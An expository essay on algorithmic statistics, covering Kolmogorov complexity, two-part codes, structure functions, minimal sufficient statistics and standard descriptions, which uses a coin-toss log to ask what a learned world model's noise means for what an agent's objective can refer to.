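# Separating structure from noise in world models, and what an agent's objective can refer to

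## Describing data by a model and the details it leaves open

Algorithmic statistics is a branch of information theory that deals with explaining a single finite piece of data. Ordinary statistics assumes a source that could produce many samples, but the survey *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) starts with one string of bits, produced by a device that nobody knows anything about or can run again. The aim is to split the string into a model, which captures its regularities, and a remainder, which is noise relative to that model. Andrei Kolmogorov introduced the main definitions in the 1970s, using a measure of complexity that he, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin had developed independently in the 1960s.

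The split also matters when designing an agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. An agent may learn a model of its surroundings from finite data, and its designer may then state its objective, the rule that ranks outcomes, in terms of that model. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, for example, proposes locating the human operator inside the agent's learned model and inferring from there what the operator wants. This proposal works only if the model represents the operator correctly.

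No learned model captures every detail. An agent that is part of its environment can only use models that fit inside that environment, a constraint that *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists among the obstacles to a theory of such agents. The natural details to drop are those that look like noise. But a detail counts as noise because it can't be compressed, regardless of whether anybody cares about it, so a model can treat as noise exactly the thing that the designer wanted the agent to look after. What can the agent's objective still refer to when that happens?

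Suppose a camera records 1,000 tosses of a coin. Writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails gives a string x of 1,000 bits, of which 110 are ones. Someone then tosses the same coin in a second series, but a screen permanently hides half of those tosses from the camera. Most people would summarize the first log as "1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads about 11% of the time". That summary omits the order of the results, which anyone with the log can still look up, and the results of the hidden tosses, which no log contains. Now suppose somebody has bet on toss 317 of the first series, or on one of the hidden tosses, and wants an agent to care about the outcome.

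### Kolmogorov complexity

Measuring what a summary leaves out requires a measure of how much there was to describe. A program is a finite string of bits that some fixed general-purpose computer, called a universal machine, can run. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs x and then halts. "Self-delimiting" means that the machine can tell from the program itself where it ends, so two programs can be joined without a separator. Making a description self-delimiting adds few bits. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives a standard code that describes a number n in about log n + 2 log log n + 1 bits (logarithms here are to base 2), or about 18 bits for n = 1,000. A string of a thousand ones therefore has low complexity, because a short loop and the number 1,000 are enough to print it.

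A program for x can be shorter if the machine also receives another string y to work from. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the smallest number of bits that such a program needs. A long file x can have a tiny conditional complexity if y is an earlier draft of it.

All this depends on the programming language, but only in a limited way. A Java interpreter written in Lisp, followed by the shortest Java program for x, is a Lisp program for x. It is longer than the Java program by the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. The same works in the other direction, so the complexities of x in the two languages differ by at most some constant C that is the same for every x. A statement holds "up to a constant", or up to O(1), if a single number bounds its error for all strings. "Up to O(log n)" allows an error of at most a fixed multiple of log n for strings of length n. This is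 small for long strings, since log n is about 10 for a thousand bits and about 20 for a million. Vereshchagin and Shen usually allow this error, partly because the several versions of complexity in the literature differ from one another by about that much.

The drawback is that the theory is about growing strings. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a claim that one particular string has complexity exactly b means very little, because changing the language can shift b. The bit counts for the coin log below are lengths under one natural code, excluding the fixed overhead, and only the large differences between them are meaningful.

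Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs of length below n − k, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in 2^k of the strings of length n can be compressed by more than k bits. With k = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand. Strings whose complexity is close to or above their length are called incompressible, and a string generated by fair coin tosses is almost always incompressible.

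The same counting argument applies within any finite set A. Fewer than one in 2^k of its members satisfy K(x|A) < log |A| − k, so for nearly every member, the shortest description given A still takes about log |A| bits. The details that distinguish such a member from the rest of A are, in this exact sense, noise relative to the model A.

No program computes K. If one did, a short search routine could take a number m, go through all strings in order, and print the first whose complexity is at least m. The routine together with m takes about c + 2 log m bits, where c is the fixed length of the routine, and for large m this is less than m. The string would then have a description shorter than its own complexity, which is impossible. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, describes this argument as a formal version of the Berry paradox, which concerns the smallest number that cannot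 be defined in a dozen words.

We can approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and keeping the shortest one that has printed x so far. The estimate never increases and eventually reaches K(x), but we can't tell when it has. An ordinary compressor such as gzip also gives an upper bound, and does so much faster.

This asymmetry matters for any claim that something is noise. A shorter program that produces a log is enough to show that the log has a hidden pattern, but showing that it has none is usually impossible. Chaitin proved that every sound formal theory has a limit such that the theory cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. Shen gives 100,000 bits as a rough upper estimate of that limit for the usual theories of arithmetic and sets. The complexity of a million fair coin tosses will almost certainly exceed the limit, but those theories cannot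 prove that it does. An agent can therefore be right that part of its data is noise and have no way to prove it.

### Two-part codes

In its simplest form, a model of x is a finite set A that contains x. Its complexity K(A) is the length of the shortest program that prints a complete list of the members of A and halts. Vereshchagin and Shen explain why the program must halt. If it could keep adding members without ever indicating that the list was complete, every string of complexity k would have an apparently excellent model with a short program, the set of all strings of complexity at most k. We could then no longer use the theory to distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

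A two-part code describes x by first giving A and then giving the position of x in the list of A's members. The position takes log |A| bits, up to rounding. This leads to the inequality on which most of the theory rests:

K(x) ≤ K(A) + log |A| + O(1)

The inequality holds because a machine can print x from the shortest program for A followed by x's position in the list of A's members. The program is self-delimiting, so the machine can detect where the program ends. It runs the program to get the list, then counts the members. The count determines how many bits the position takes up, so the machine reads that many more bits, looks up the member at that position and prints it. The instructions for these steps have a fixed length, which is the O(1) term. The inequality can be far from tight, because x may have a much shorter program that doesn't use A.

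For the coin log, the obvious model is the set of all strings of length 1,000 with exactly 110 ones. Naming it takes about 18 bits for the length and another 10 for the number of ones. The set has about 2^495 members, so specifying the position of x in it takes about 495 bits. The total is about 523 bits, roughly half of what it takes to write the log out. Grünwald and Vitányi work through the general case of k ones in n tosses and show that for most such strings no description is appreciably shorter. For those strings, the order of the tosses is noise relative to this set. But a log with 110 ones followed by 890 zeros belongs to the same set and has a very short program, so its order is not noise.

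The definition of a model allows sets other than this one, and two of them are always available. The table compares all three, assuming that the order of the tosses has no further pattern.

| Model of the coin log | Model part (bits) | Noise part (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of length 1,000 | about 18 | 1,000 | about 1,018 |
| Strings of length 1,000 with 110 ones | about 28 | about 495 | about 523 |
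| The single-element set {x} | about 523 | 0 | about 523 |

The set of all strings of x's length is about as simple as a model can be, but it underfits, because it records only the length of x and misses the bias of the coin. The set {x} overfits. It records every property of x, including the accidental ones, and explains nothing, because describing the model is the same as describing the data.

These two models would also be poor foundations for an objective. With the set of all strings, an objective that takes only the model as input could refer only to the number of tosses. With {x}, it could refer to toss 317 and, equally, to every other accident of the log, but nothing in the model would represent a coin with a bias. The middle model lets an objective refer to something close to the bias but not to the result of toss 317, because about 11% of the model's members have a one in that place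 and 89% have a zero.

Minimizing total length rules out the set of all strings but not {x}, which ties with the sensible model. Breaking the tie requires another criterion, such as preferring the simplest model whose total is near the minimum. Kolmogorov's structure function and the minimal sufficient statistic formalize this preference.

A model can also be a probability distribution P, in which case the noise part takes −log P(x) bits. For independent tosses with an 11% chance of heads, each 1 takes about 3.18 bits and each 0 about 0.17, which adds up to 500 bits for the log. That is five more than with the set, because the distribution does not fix the number of 1s exactly. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that the two kinds of model are nearly interchangeable for a single string, since any distribution can be replaced by a set with O(log n) extra bits. Sets are easier to count with, but the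 distribution extends naturally to tosses outside the log. If we assume the coin is the same, we can apply the distribution to the second series, where it gives each hidden toss an 11% chance of heads. No observation will ever sharpen that figure for the hidden tosses.

### The universal prior

A two-part code commits itself to one model. Solomonoff's approach was to keep every hypothesis and to let program length decide how much each one counts. In one of the schemes of Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, the prior probability of a sequence depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine produce it. The modern version, as Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, present it, is easy to picture. Feed a universal machine with fair coin flips in place of a program. A given program p of length ℓ(p) turns up with probability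 2^(−ℓ(p)), so the chance that the machine prints x is

m(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p that output x

The programs are self-delimiting, meaning that none is the beginning of another, so the probabilities add up to at most one. Leonid Levin proved that −log m(x) equals K(x) up to a constant. Simple strings get high probability, and complex ones get low but nonzero probability.

This prior is attractive because it loses at most a constant factor to any computable rival. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) explains that if f is a computable distribution, then m(x) is at least f(x) divided by 2^(K(f) + O(1)). If the law of the coin takes 20 bits to write down, then, ignoring the O(1) term, the universal prior gives any log at least about a millionth of the probability that the true law gives it, however long the log grows. Solomonoff proved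 an even more useful property in 1978 for a version of the prior that handles growing sequences. When this version predicts bits drawn from a computable law μ, its expected squared errors over the whole infinite sequence sum to at most K(μ) · (ln 2)/2, which is about 7 for a 20-bit law.

Like K, the prior is not computable. It also does not separate structure from noise, because it gives a probability for the next toss by combining all hypotheses, without selecting a single model whose parts an objective could refer to.

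### An agent as a model, an objective and a search

The standard idealised agent, AIXI, combines this prior with planning. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000, and theorists still use it as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places "Universal AI" at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Its history is the sequence of all actions and percepts. Its model is a weighted mixture of all the environments ν that a program could describe, each starting with weight 2^(−K(ν)) and gaining or losing weight as percepts arrive. Its objective is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted. Its search looks for the action that leads to the highest expected total, alternating between averaging over possible percepts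 and taking the best next action, out to the end of the agent's lifetime. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) sets out the full rule for this classical agent before turning to a quantum version.

Reward is only one choice of objective. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace it with a utility function u that assigns a value to each history h. A policy π, a rule for choosing actions, then has the value

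V(π) = the sum over ν of w(ν) · E[u(h) | ν, π]

where w(ν) is the weight of environment ν and E is the expected value if the agent follows π in ν. They prove that an optimal policy exists for continuous utility functions. One complication is that some hypotheses in the mixture predict only a finite stretch of history and then stop. The theorist has to decide whether to read the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies or as plain ignorance, and the choice affects which policies come out best.

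The choice of prior also matters more for action than for prediction. In prediction, changing the programming language alters the error bound by a constant, and the data eventually correct for a poor prior. An agent gets data only about the things it tries. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", which puts heavy weight on an environment where any departure from some arbitrary policy leads to zero reward forever. The agent may never depart from that policy, and so never learn that departing doesn't have this result.

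In this ideal picture, the agent keeps its whole history, so its utility function can depend on toss 317 even though every sensible model of the log treats that toss as noise. If an agent with limited memory keeps only the model, its utility function cannot depend on that toss. The hidden tosses appear in no history, so either agent's objective can refer to them only through latent variables, which are unobserved quantities included in a model to explain the observations.

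## How algorithmic statistics chooses a model for one piece of data

Total code length can't separate the sensible model of the coin log from the single-element set {x}, because the two tie. In a 1974 talk in Tallinn, Kolmogorov proposed asking how small a set can contain the data at each level of complexity, from the simplest models to the most detailed. He published only a few lines about the idea, and Vereshchagin and Vitányi later worked out the theory in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*.

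### The structure function

For a string x and a complexity bound i, the structure function is

h_x(i) = the smallest value of log |A| over all finite sets A that contain x and have K(A) ≤ i

The function h_x(i) gives the length of the shortest noise part when the model's description is limited to i bits. For a string of length n, the curve starts near n, since the set of all n-bit strings takes very few bits to describe. It reaches 0 once i is about K(x), which is enough bits to describe the set {x}. In between, it can't fall below the line i + h_x(i) = K(x) by more than a constant, because no two-part code is shorter than the shortest description of x. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call this line the sufficiency line.

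The table below shows the curve for the coin log. It treats the length of 1,000 as known, which removes about 18 bits from each model part given earlier. Some rows use coarser sets, where two bits specify which quarter of the range from 0 to 1,000 contains the number of ones, or three bits specify which eighth.

| Model of the coin log | Model part (bits, about) | Noise part (bits, about) | Total |
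|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of length 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strings with at most 250 ones | 2 | 807 | 809 |
| Strings with at most 125 ones | 3 | 539 | 542 |
| Strings with exactly 110 ones | 10 | 495 | 505 |
| One of 2^100 equal parts of the set with 110 ones | 110 | 395 | 505 |
| The single-element set {x} | 505 | 0 | 505 |

These are lengths under one natural code, so the true curve may be slightly lower in places. The first three bits of model reduce the noise by about 461 bits, and the next seven reduce it by another 44. After that, each extra bit of model removes one bit of noise. Kolmogorov singled out this shape in his abstract, an early drop followed by a one-for-one exchange. He wrote that a string with no simple definition is random only in a negative sense, and that a string is random in the positive, probabilistic sense only if its curve has this shape.

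The coin log illustrates the theorems below, but they don't guarantee anything about its 10-bit model part. They locate the curve only to within O(log n), and log 1,000 is about 10, so the difference between a 10-bit model part and an empty one is within that margin of error. The 10 bits can disappear from the model part if we allow distributions as models. One such distribution picks a number of ones at random from 0 to 1,000 and then picks a random string with that many ones. It is about as simple as the set of all strings, yet it gives the coin log a probability of about 2^(−505), so the two-part code has roughly 0 bits for the model and 505 for the data. The number of ones is now part of the noise, and an objective that takes only this distribution as input couldn't refer to the fact that the coin favors tails. A longer log wouldn't help, since stating the number of ones in n tosses never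 takes more than about log n bits.

### Moving bits between the two parts

One can always lengthen the model part and shorten the noise part by about the same amount. Given a set A that contains x, one can list its members in order, cut the list into 2^s blocks of equal size, and keep the block that contains x. The new set is 2^s times smaller, so the noise part loses s bits. Naming the block adds s bits to the model part, plus O(log s) to make the block number self-delimiting. The fifth row of the table comes from the fourth in this way, with s = 100. The structure function therefore falls by about one bit or more for each bit added to the model.

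The reverse move needs a simpler set that is larger by only a factor of two for each bit saved, and such a set may not exist. To move seven bits from the model part to the noise part of the 110-ones model, we would need a set of about 2^502 strings that takes three bits to describe. The three-bit set in the table is too large, with about 2^539 members.

This gives Vereshchagin and Shen a reason to break ties in favor of the larger set, because it can be turned into the more detailed models with the same total, but a detailed model may not be convertible back into the larger set. The blocks are also arbitrary because they depend on the order of the list, so the 100 extra bits in the fifth row record accidents of this particular log and no new regularity.

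### Two kinds of deficiency

Apart from being short, a two-part code should describe x as an ordinary member of its model. The randomness deficiency

d(x|A) = log |A| − K(x|A)

measures how far x falls short of this. By the counting argument given earlier, fewer than one member of A in 2^c has a deficiency above c. A member with a small deficiency has every simply describable property that nearly all members share. In the set with 110 ones, for example, nearly all members have ones in both halves. Only about one in 2^120 has all its ones among the first 500 tosses, so a log of that kind could be described by its position in this much smaller group, and its deficiency is at least about 120 bits.

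The optimality deficiency

δ(x, A) = K(A) + log |A| − K(x)

is the number of bits by which the two-part code exceeds the shortest description of x. On the graph, it is the distance between the model's point and the sufficiency line. The first three models in the table have optimality deficiencies of about 495, 304 and 37 bits, and the others have none.

For every model in the table, the randomness deficiency has the same value. This is because all of these sets are easy to compute from x. In general, subtracting one definition from the other gives K(A) + K(x|A) − K(x). The first two terms add up to the complexity of the pair (A, x), up to O(log n). Taking away K(x) leaves the bits needed to specify A for someone who already has x:

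δ(x, A) − d(x|A) = K(A|x), up to O(log n)

So the optimality deficiency is the misfit between model and data plus any information in the model that is not in the data. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi (2001), in a paper also titled *Algorithmic Statistics*, proved a sharper form of this. A set has negligible optimality deficiency exactly when x is typical of it and the set can be computed from the shortest program for x with a constant number of extra bits.

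Vereshchagin and Shen use an extreme example to separate the two deficiencies. Let x be an incompressible string of n bits, such as a log of fair coin tosses, and let y be an unrelated incompressible string of the same length. The model is the set of all n-bit strings except y. Since x is a typical member of this set, its randomness deficiency is about 0. But the set has complexity n, because y can be recovered from it as the one missing string. The two-part code therefore takes 2n bits when n would be enough, and the extra n bits describe only y.

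Gács, Tromp and Vitányi give a less artificial case. Let y be a random string, let the model be the set of strings that have a zero wherever y has a one, and let x be a random member of that set. This is like tossing two fair coins, where x records a one only when both land heads, and y records the results of one coin, which nobody observed. For 1,000 tosses, naming the set takes about 1,000 bits and leaves about 500 bits of noise. Yet x looks just like a log of a single coin that lands heads 25% of the time, and its shortest description takes only about 811 bits. The optimality deficiency is about 689 bits, which is the amount of information in y that x doesn't reveal.

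In this second case, the rejected model accurately describes how the data were generated. Minimizing code length favors the single biased coin, and an objective stated in terms of that coin cannot refer to a particular result in y.

### Minimal sufficient statistics and sophistication

A set A is a sufficient statistic for x if its optimality deficiency is below some small tolerance. The term comes from ordinary statistics, where Ronald Fisher used it for a summary that keeps all the relevant information in a sample. The minimal sufficient statistic is the sufficient statistic with the lowest complexity. On the graph, it is the model at the first point where the curve reaches the sufficiency line.

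Vereshchagin and Vitányi use the same graph to identify underfitting and overfitting. To the left of this point, models underfit because every one misses some regularity in the data, and the height of the curve above the line measures how much. To the right, models overfit because the added complexity only describes noise. For the coin log, if models are sets, the point is at about 10 bits, so the tie goes to the set of logs with 110 ones rather than {x}.

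They also connect the curve to lossy compression, which saves space by discarding detail. To send a picture of rain over a narrow channel, the sender can transmit only that it is raining and let the receiver place the drops at random. The reconstructed picture will serve as well as the original for anyone who cares about the rain in general, but not for someone who cares about one particular drop.

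When every finite set is allowed as a model, a sufficient statistic always exists, because {x} is one. A narrower class may not contain one. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi consider a natural class for coin tosses, in which each model fixes only the number of ones. For the alternating string 1010…10 of length 1,000, the only available model is the set of strings with 500 ones. It leaves about 995 bits of noise, although a program of a few bits can produce the string once the length is known, so the model is not sufficient. In ordinary statistics, the number of ones is a sufficient statistic for any sequence of tosses, since it contains all the sequence's information about the bias. The algorithmic criterion is stricter because it applies to the individual sequence and takes account of patterns that no bias would explain.

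Moshe Koppel arrived at a closely related quantity in the 1980s and called it sophistication. His models are programs. He wanted to separate an object's total complexity from its "meaningful" complexity, since a random object has the highest possible total and no structure at all. In the version of Vitányi, in *Meaningful Information*, a model is a total computable function f, meaning one that gives an output for every input. The noise part is the shortest input d for which f(d) = x, and its length is written l_x(f). The sophistication of x is then

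soph(x) = the smallest K(f) over all total f with K(f) + l_x(f) = K(x), up to a constant

The definition fails without the requirement that f be total. A universal machine computes a function that is undefined for some inputs, because some programs never halt. If that function counted as a model, it would be a perfect one for every string. The model part would have constant length, the shortest program for x would go into the noise part, and every string would have a sophistication of about 0. Vitányi concludes that no class of models is suitable if it contains one that can imitate all the others. The requirement that a set have a program that prints a complete list of its elements serves the same purpose.

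Given this restriction, the choice between sets, distributions and total functions changes the amount of structure by at most O(log n). A set can be converted into a function that takes a position in a list of the set's members and returns the member at that position. A function can be converted into the set of all its outputs for inputs of the same length as d. The coin log again falls within the margin of error. A fixed function can read the number of ones from the first 10 bits of its input and the position of x from the rest, which gives the log a sophistication of about 0.

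Most strings have low sophistication, since the function that returns its input unchanged is an adequate model of any incompressible string. But Vitányi proved that for every length n, some strings have sophistication of at least about n − log n − 2 log log n. The simplest adequate model of such a string is about as complex as the string itself, so nearly all the information in the string counts as structure.

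### Which curves are possible

The structure function starts no higher than n, falls by at least one bit per bit of model, and reaches 0 near K(x). Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that there are essentially no other constraints. For any sequence of whole numbers t_0 > t_1 > … > t_k with t_0 ≤ n and t_k = 0, there is a string with length about n and complexity about k whose structure function follows the values t_i. The errors in all three are at most O(log n) + O(m), where m is the complexity of the sequence.

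The proof constructs the string by elimination. For each i from 0 to k, it considers all sets with complexity at most i and at most 2^(t_i) members. There are about 2^i such sets, so together they contain at most about 2^(i + t_i) strings. This is no more than 2^n, because i + t_i never increases along the sequence. Lowering the size limits slightly ensures that some n-bit string belongs to none of the sets. The proof takes x to be the first such string in alphabetical order. Therefore x has no model that would put its curve noticeably below the target.

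It remains to show that the curve isn't above the target either, which means finding a set of about 2^(t_i) strings with complexity about i that contains x. The following procedure produces one:

1. Start with the first 2^(t_i) strings of length n as the candidate set.
2. Run all short programs in parallel. Whenever one of them prints one of the sets to be avoided, for any level of complexity, cross out its members.
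3. Whenever every string in the candidate set has been crossed out, replace it with the first 2^(t_i) strings that remain.

The candidate always contains the first string not yet crossed out, so the last candidate contains x. To identify the last candidate, we need only n, the target sequence and the number of replacements. Sets of complexity at most i can trigger only about 2^i replacements, because there are only about 2^i such sets. Every other replacement requires sets of higher complexity to cross out all 2^(t_i) strings in a candidate. Those sets contain at most about 2^(i + t_i) strings in total, so they can also cause only about 2^i replacements. Writing down the number of replacements therefore takes about i bits, so the last candidate has complexity about i, as required.

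Knowing only a string's complexity therefore tells us little about how it divides into structure and noise. The coin log has 1,000 bits and a complexity of about 505. By the theorem, another string has about the same length and complexity, but its curve stays as high as possible for as long as possible. A 400-bit model of that string still leaves about 600 bits of noise, and each further bit of model removes only about one bit of noise until the model reaches about 505 bits, where the noise drops to zero. Such a string has essentially two explanations, "some string of 1,000 bits" and the string itself.

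Vereshchagin and Shen call strings of this kind antistochastic. They report that an antistochastic string of complexity k can be recovered from any k of its bits, given O(log n) bits of extra information. In the example, any 505 of the 1,000 bits would be enough, along with that extra information.

Probably no one will ever observe such a string. A string whose curve reaches the line late must contain much information about the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop. Levin proved an early version of the theorem when Kolmogorov asked him how the curve could behave. He told Vereshchagin and Vitányi that he never published it because he does not believe that strings with that much information about the halting problem exist in the world.

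The shape of the curve doesn't depend on how a camera stores its recording. If f is a computable one-to-one rearrangement of all strings, then replacing x by f(x) shifts the curve by at most K(f) plus a constant, in either direction. For example, swapping the symbols for heads and tails makes no difference. But replacing x by its own shortest program can change the shape. Shortest programs are incompressible, so the new curve drops to the line at once, whatever the old one looked like. No computer program can carry out this replacement for every string, so an agent couldn't use it to recode its data.

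### Why short codes give good fit

Suppose we care only about fit and limit models to complexity i. The best achievable fit is

β_x(i) = the smallest value of d(x|A) over all finite sets A that contain x and have K(A) ≤ i

A model chosen for its short code need not, on the face of it, achieve this value. The code length includes the cost of naming the model, which has nothing to do with whether x is typical of it. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi had shown that the fit is at least as good as the code length suggests, because d(x|A) never exceeds δ(x, A) by more than a constant. They left open whether some model with a long code might fit much better than every model with a short one. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that none does:

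β_x(i) = h_x(i) + i − K(x), up to O(log n)

At each level of complexity, a set that minimizes the length of the two-part code therefore also has nearly the lowest randomness deficiency available. This holds for every individual string, whereas the guarantees of ordinary statistics hold with high probability over possible samples. It also holds when no model simple enough to be allowed correctly describes the source of the data.

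The proof uses the irrelevant information in a model to show how the model can be simplified. Let A be a set with complexity i and 2^j members, and suppose that its code is k bits longer than its fit warrants, so that K(A|x) is about k. Someone who has x can list all sets of this complexity and size that contain x. If the list were much shorter than 2^k, A's position in it would describe A, given x, in fewer than k bits, which is impossible. So x belongs to about 2^k sets as good as A.

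Few strings can be that popular. All the sets of this complexity and size have at most about 2^(i+j) places between them, so at most about 2^(i+j−k) strings appear in 2^k sets or more. With some care about the order in which these strings turn up, we can divide them into about 2^(i−k) blocks of at most 2^j strings. The block that contains x is a new model B. It is no larger than A, and naming it takes only about i − k bits. Vereshchagin and Shen state the result as follows:

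K(B) ≤ K(A) − k + O(log n) and δ(x, B) ≤ d(x|A) + O(log n)

For example, an incompressible x has about 2^n models of the form "all n-bit strings except y", one for each possible irrelevant string y, and nearly all of them are equally good. Here i, j and k are all about n. The construction gives a model with complexity near 0 and about 2^n members, which amounts to the set of all n-bit strings. This model drops the information about y and fits x just as well.

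This theorem matters because nobody can compute the fit. Any estimate of K(x|A), like any estimate of K(x), may be too high, so the true deficiency may be larger than estimated. The best achievable fit, β_x(i), is even harder to estimate. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that no algorithm can approximate it steadily from above or below to any useful precision.

Code lengths, by contrast, can be compared. Vereshchagin and Shen imagine several scientists competing to explain the same data x, each offering a set A that contains x and a program p that prints A. No scientist can prove that x is typical of the proposed set, but anyone can add the length of p to log |A| and find the lowest total. The total also limits how bad the fit can be, since d(x|A) + K(x) is at most this total plus a constant.

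A search for short codes can run without supervision. It works like the approximation of K(x), except that it keeps the pair of program and set with the lowest total code length so far. A replaced pair never returns, so the search settles on a final answer after finitely many changes, though again without any sign that it has done so. If the search accepts a new model only when it saves more than a fixed multiple of log n bits, each change improves the fit, unless the saving came only from finding a shorter program for the old model.

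The noise part must have its full length of log |A| bits, because compressing it can hide how poorly a model fits the data. Vereshchagin and Vitányi illustrate this with data consisting of 1,000 zeros. The noise part takes 1,000 bits under the hypothesis of a fair coin and none under the hypothesis of a coin that always lands tails. If we replaced the noise part with the shortest program for the data given the model, it would take only a few bits under either hypothesis, because "print 1,000 zeros" is a short program, and we would have no reason to reject the fair coin.

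Good explanations in this sense are also good predictors. Suppose a strategy assigns a probability to each next bit of x, and its loss is −log p bits when the bit that occurs had probability p. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that the lowest total loss for a strategy of complexity i is h_x(i), up to O(log n) in both the complexity and the loss. A set can be used as a predictor by taking the members that agree with the bits seen so far and using the fraction that continue with a one as the probability of a one. For the coin log, the set of strings with 110 ones gives a predictor whose total loss is exactly the 495 bits of the log's noise part.

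These results don't give a way to find the minimal sufficient statistic. The search eventually reaches the best model for a chosen complexity bound, but choosing the right bound requires knowing where the curve meets the line. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that no algorithm can always locate that point to within about n/(10 log n) bits, even when given the exact value of K(x). For a string of a million bits, this margin is about 5,000 bits.

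### When the best model is unique

When two models are equally good by every measure above, an objective may still have something to refer to in only one of them. For example, one model of a log of 1,000 fair coin tosses fixes the first 500 results and leaves the rest open, and another fixes only the last 500. Each takes about 500 bits to describe and leaves 500 bits of noise, so both are at the same point of the curve and both are sufficient statistics. Yet they have no information in common, since the two halves of a random string are independent. An agent can have an objective that depends on the result of toss 317 if it keeps the first model, but not if it keeps the second.

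This happens where the curve falls by one bit for each bit added to the model, because the added bits there record an arbitrary part of the noise. In this example, the minimal sufficient statistic is the set of all 1,000-bit strings, which records neither half.

Where the curve drops more steeply just before a point, all models at that point contain the same information. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that from any model A of x we can compute, with O(log n) extra bits, a canonical model B of x whose complexity and two-part code length are no greater than A's, up to O(log n). Because of the steep drop, slightly simpler models need much longer noise parts, so if B were much simpler than A, it would lie below the curve, where no model can lie. A and B therefore have about the same complexity. Since B is easy to compute from A and contains as much information, A is also easy to compute from B. Any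 other model A′ at the same point leads to a canonical model with the same information, so A and A′ can be computed from each other with O(log n) extra bits.

This guarantee is trivial for the coin log. Its curve does drop steeply before reaching the line, but any two 10-bit models can be computed from each other with about 10 extra bits, whatever they contain. Uniqueness is informative only when the minimal model is much larger than log n. In that case, the content of the shared information depends on how the canonical models are built.

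## Why the best model may say nothing about the data

The canonical models that make the best model unique come from a construction that barely uses the data. Vereshchagin and Shen call these models standard descriptions. They prove that all standard descriptions of the same complexity contain nearly the same information, whichever strings they describe, and that this information is about which programs eventually halt.

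### Standard descriptions and the halting number

To build a standard description of a string x, choose a number m that is at least K(x) and proceed as follows:

1. Run all programs of at most m bits in parallel, and write down each new string that one of them prints. This eventually lists all strings of complexity at most m.
2. Let Ω_m be the number of strings on the complete list. Write Ω_m as a sum of decreasing powers of 2.
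3. Cut the list into consecutive portions of those sizes.
4. Take the portion that contains x.

If the list had 13 strings, the portions would have 8, 4 and 1 members, and the tenth string would be in the portion with 4.

The real list has about 2^m strings, so Ω_m has about m binary digits. No algorithm can compute Ω_m from m, because there is no way to tell when the list is complete. But a program that prints one portion and halts doesn't need all the digits. In the example, 13 is 1101 in binary, and the first two digits are enough to work out that the second portion runs from the ninth string to the twelfth. In general, a portion with 2^j members takes about m − j bits to describe and leaves j bits of noise, for a total of about m. When m = K(x), the portion containing x is therefore a sufficient statistic for x.

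Given a standard description of complexity i, we can run the listing until all members of the portion have appeared. At most about 2^j strings then remain, so we know Ω_m with an error of about 2^j, which gives us its first i digits. Up to O(log m) bits, these digits contain the same information as the first i digits of Chaitin's halting number Ω, the probability that a universal machine halts when run on fair coin flips.

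The first i digits of Ω determine which programs of at most i bits halt. To find them, we can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−ℓ) to a running total whenever a program of length ℓ halts. Once the total reaches the value given by the first i digits, any program of at most i bits that is still running will never halt, because halting would push the total above Ω. This procedure depends on x only through the value of i.

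Vereshchagin and Shen apply this result to a digitized copy of an old recording covered in dust and scratches. Suppose that the curves of two unrelated recordings both drop steeply just before reaching the sufficiency line at 5,000 bits. Their best models, the minimal sufficient statistics, then contain the same information, roughly the first 5,000 digits of Ω, and neither contains the music. They write that this "looks like a failure". One might hope that the statistic would instead consist of the original performance and the general character of the noise, with the individual scratches left to the noise part, so that finding it would restore the sound.

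For an ordinary recording, the best model contains almost no information. Let k be the complexity of the recording x. If x came late in the list of strings of complexity at most k, we could learn many digits of Ω_k from x by running the listing until x appeared. A recording that contains no such information must therefore come early, in a large portion of the list that takes only a few digits to specify.

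Suppose a ten-million-bit recording has a complexity of four million bits, with one million for the music and three million for the scratches. The natural model has a model part of one million bits and a noise part of three million. The early portion of the list has a model part of perhaps a few dozen bits and a noise part of about four million. The totals are nearly the same, so the best model is the simpler one, the early portion of the list. All the music is then in the noise part, encoded in the recording's position in the list, so an objective that takes only this model as input cannot refer to any of the music.

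Requiring a model's program to print a complete list and halt doesn't prevent the best model from being uninformative about the data. Under this requirement, the full list of strings of complexity at most k needs a long program, but an early portion of the list still needs only a short one. The requirement only forces the model part to include information about when to stop, which is information about halting rather than about the data.

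### Non-stochastic strings

A few strings do have large minimal models. A string x is (α, β)-stochastic if it belongs to some finite set A with K(A) ≤ α and d(x|A) ≤ β, and it is non-stochastic if no such set exists even for fairly large α and β. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that, for some constant c, there are n-bit strings that are not (α, β)-stochastic whenever α + 2β < n − c log n. For example, some million-bit strings have no model whose complexity and deficiency are both at most 300,000. The antistochastic strings described earlier are an extreme case. According to Vitányi, Kolmogorov questioned whether such strings can occur in nature.

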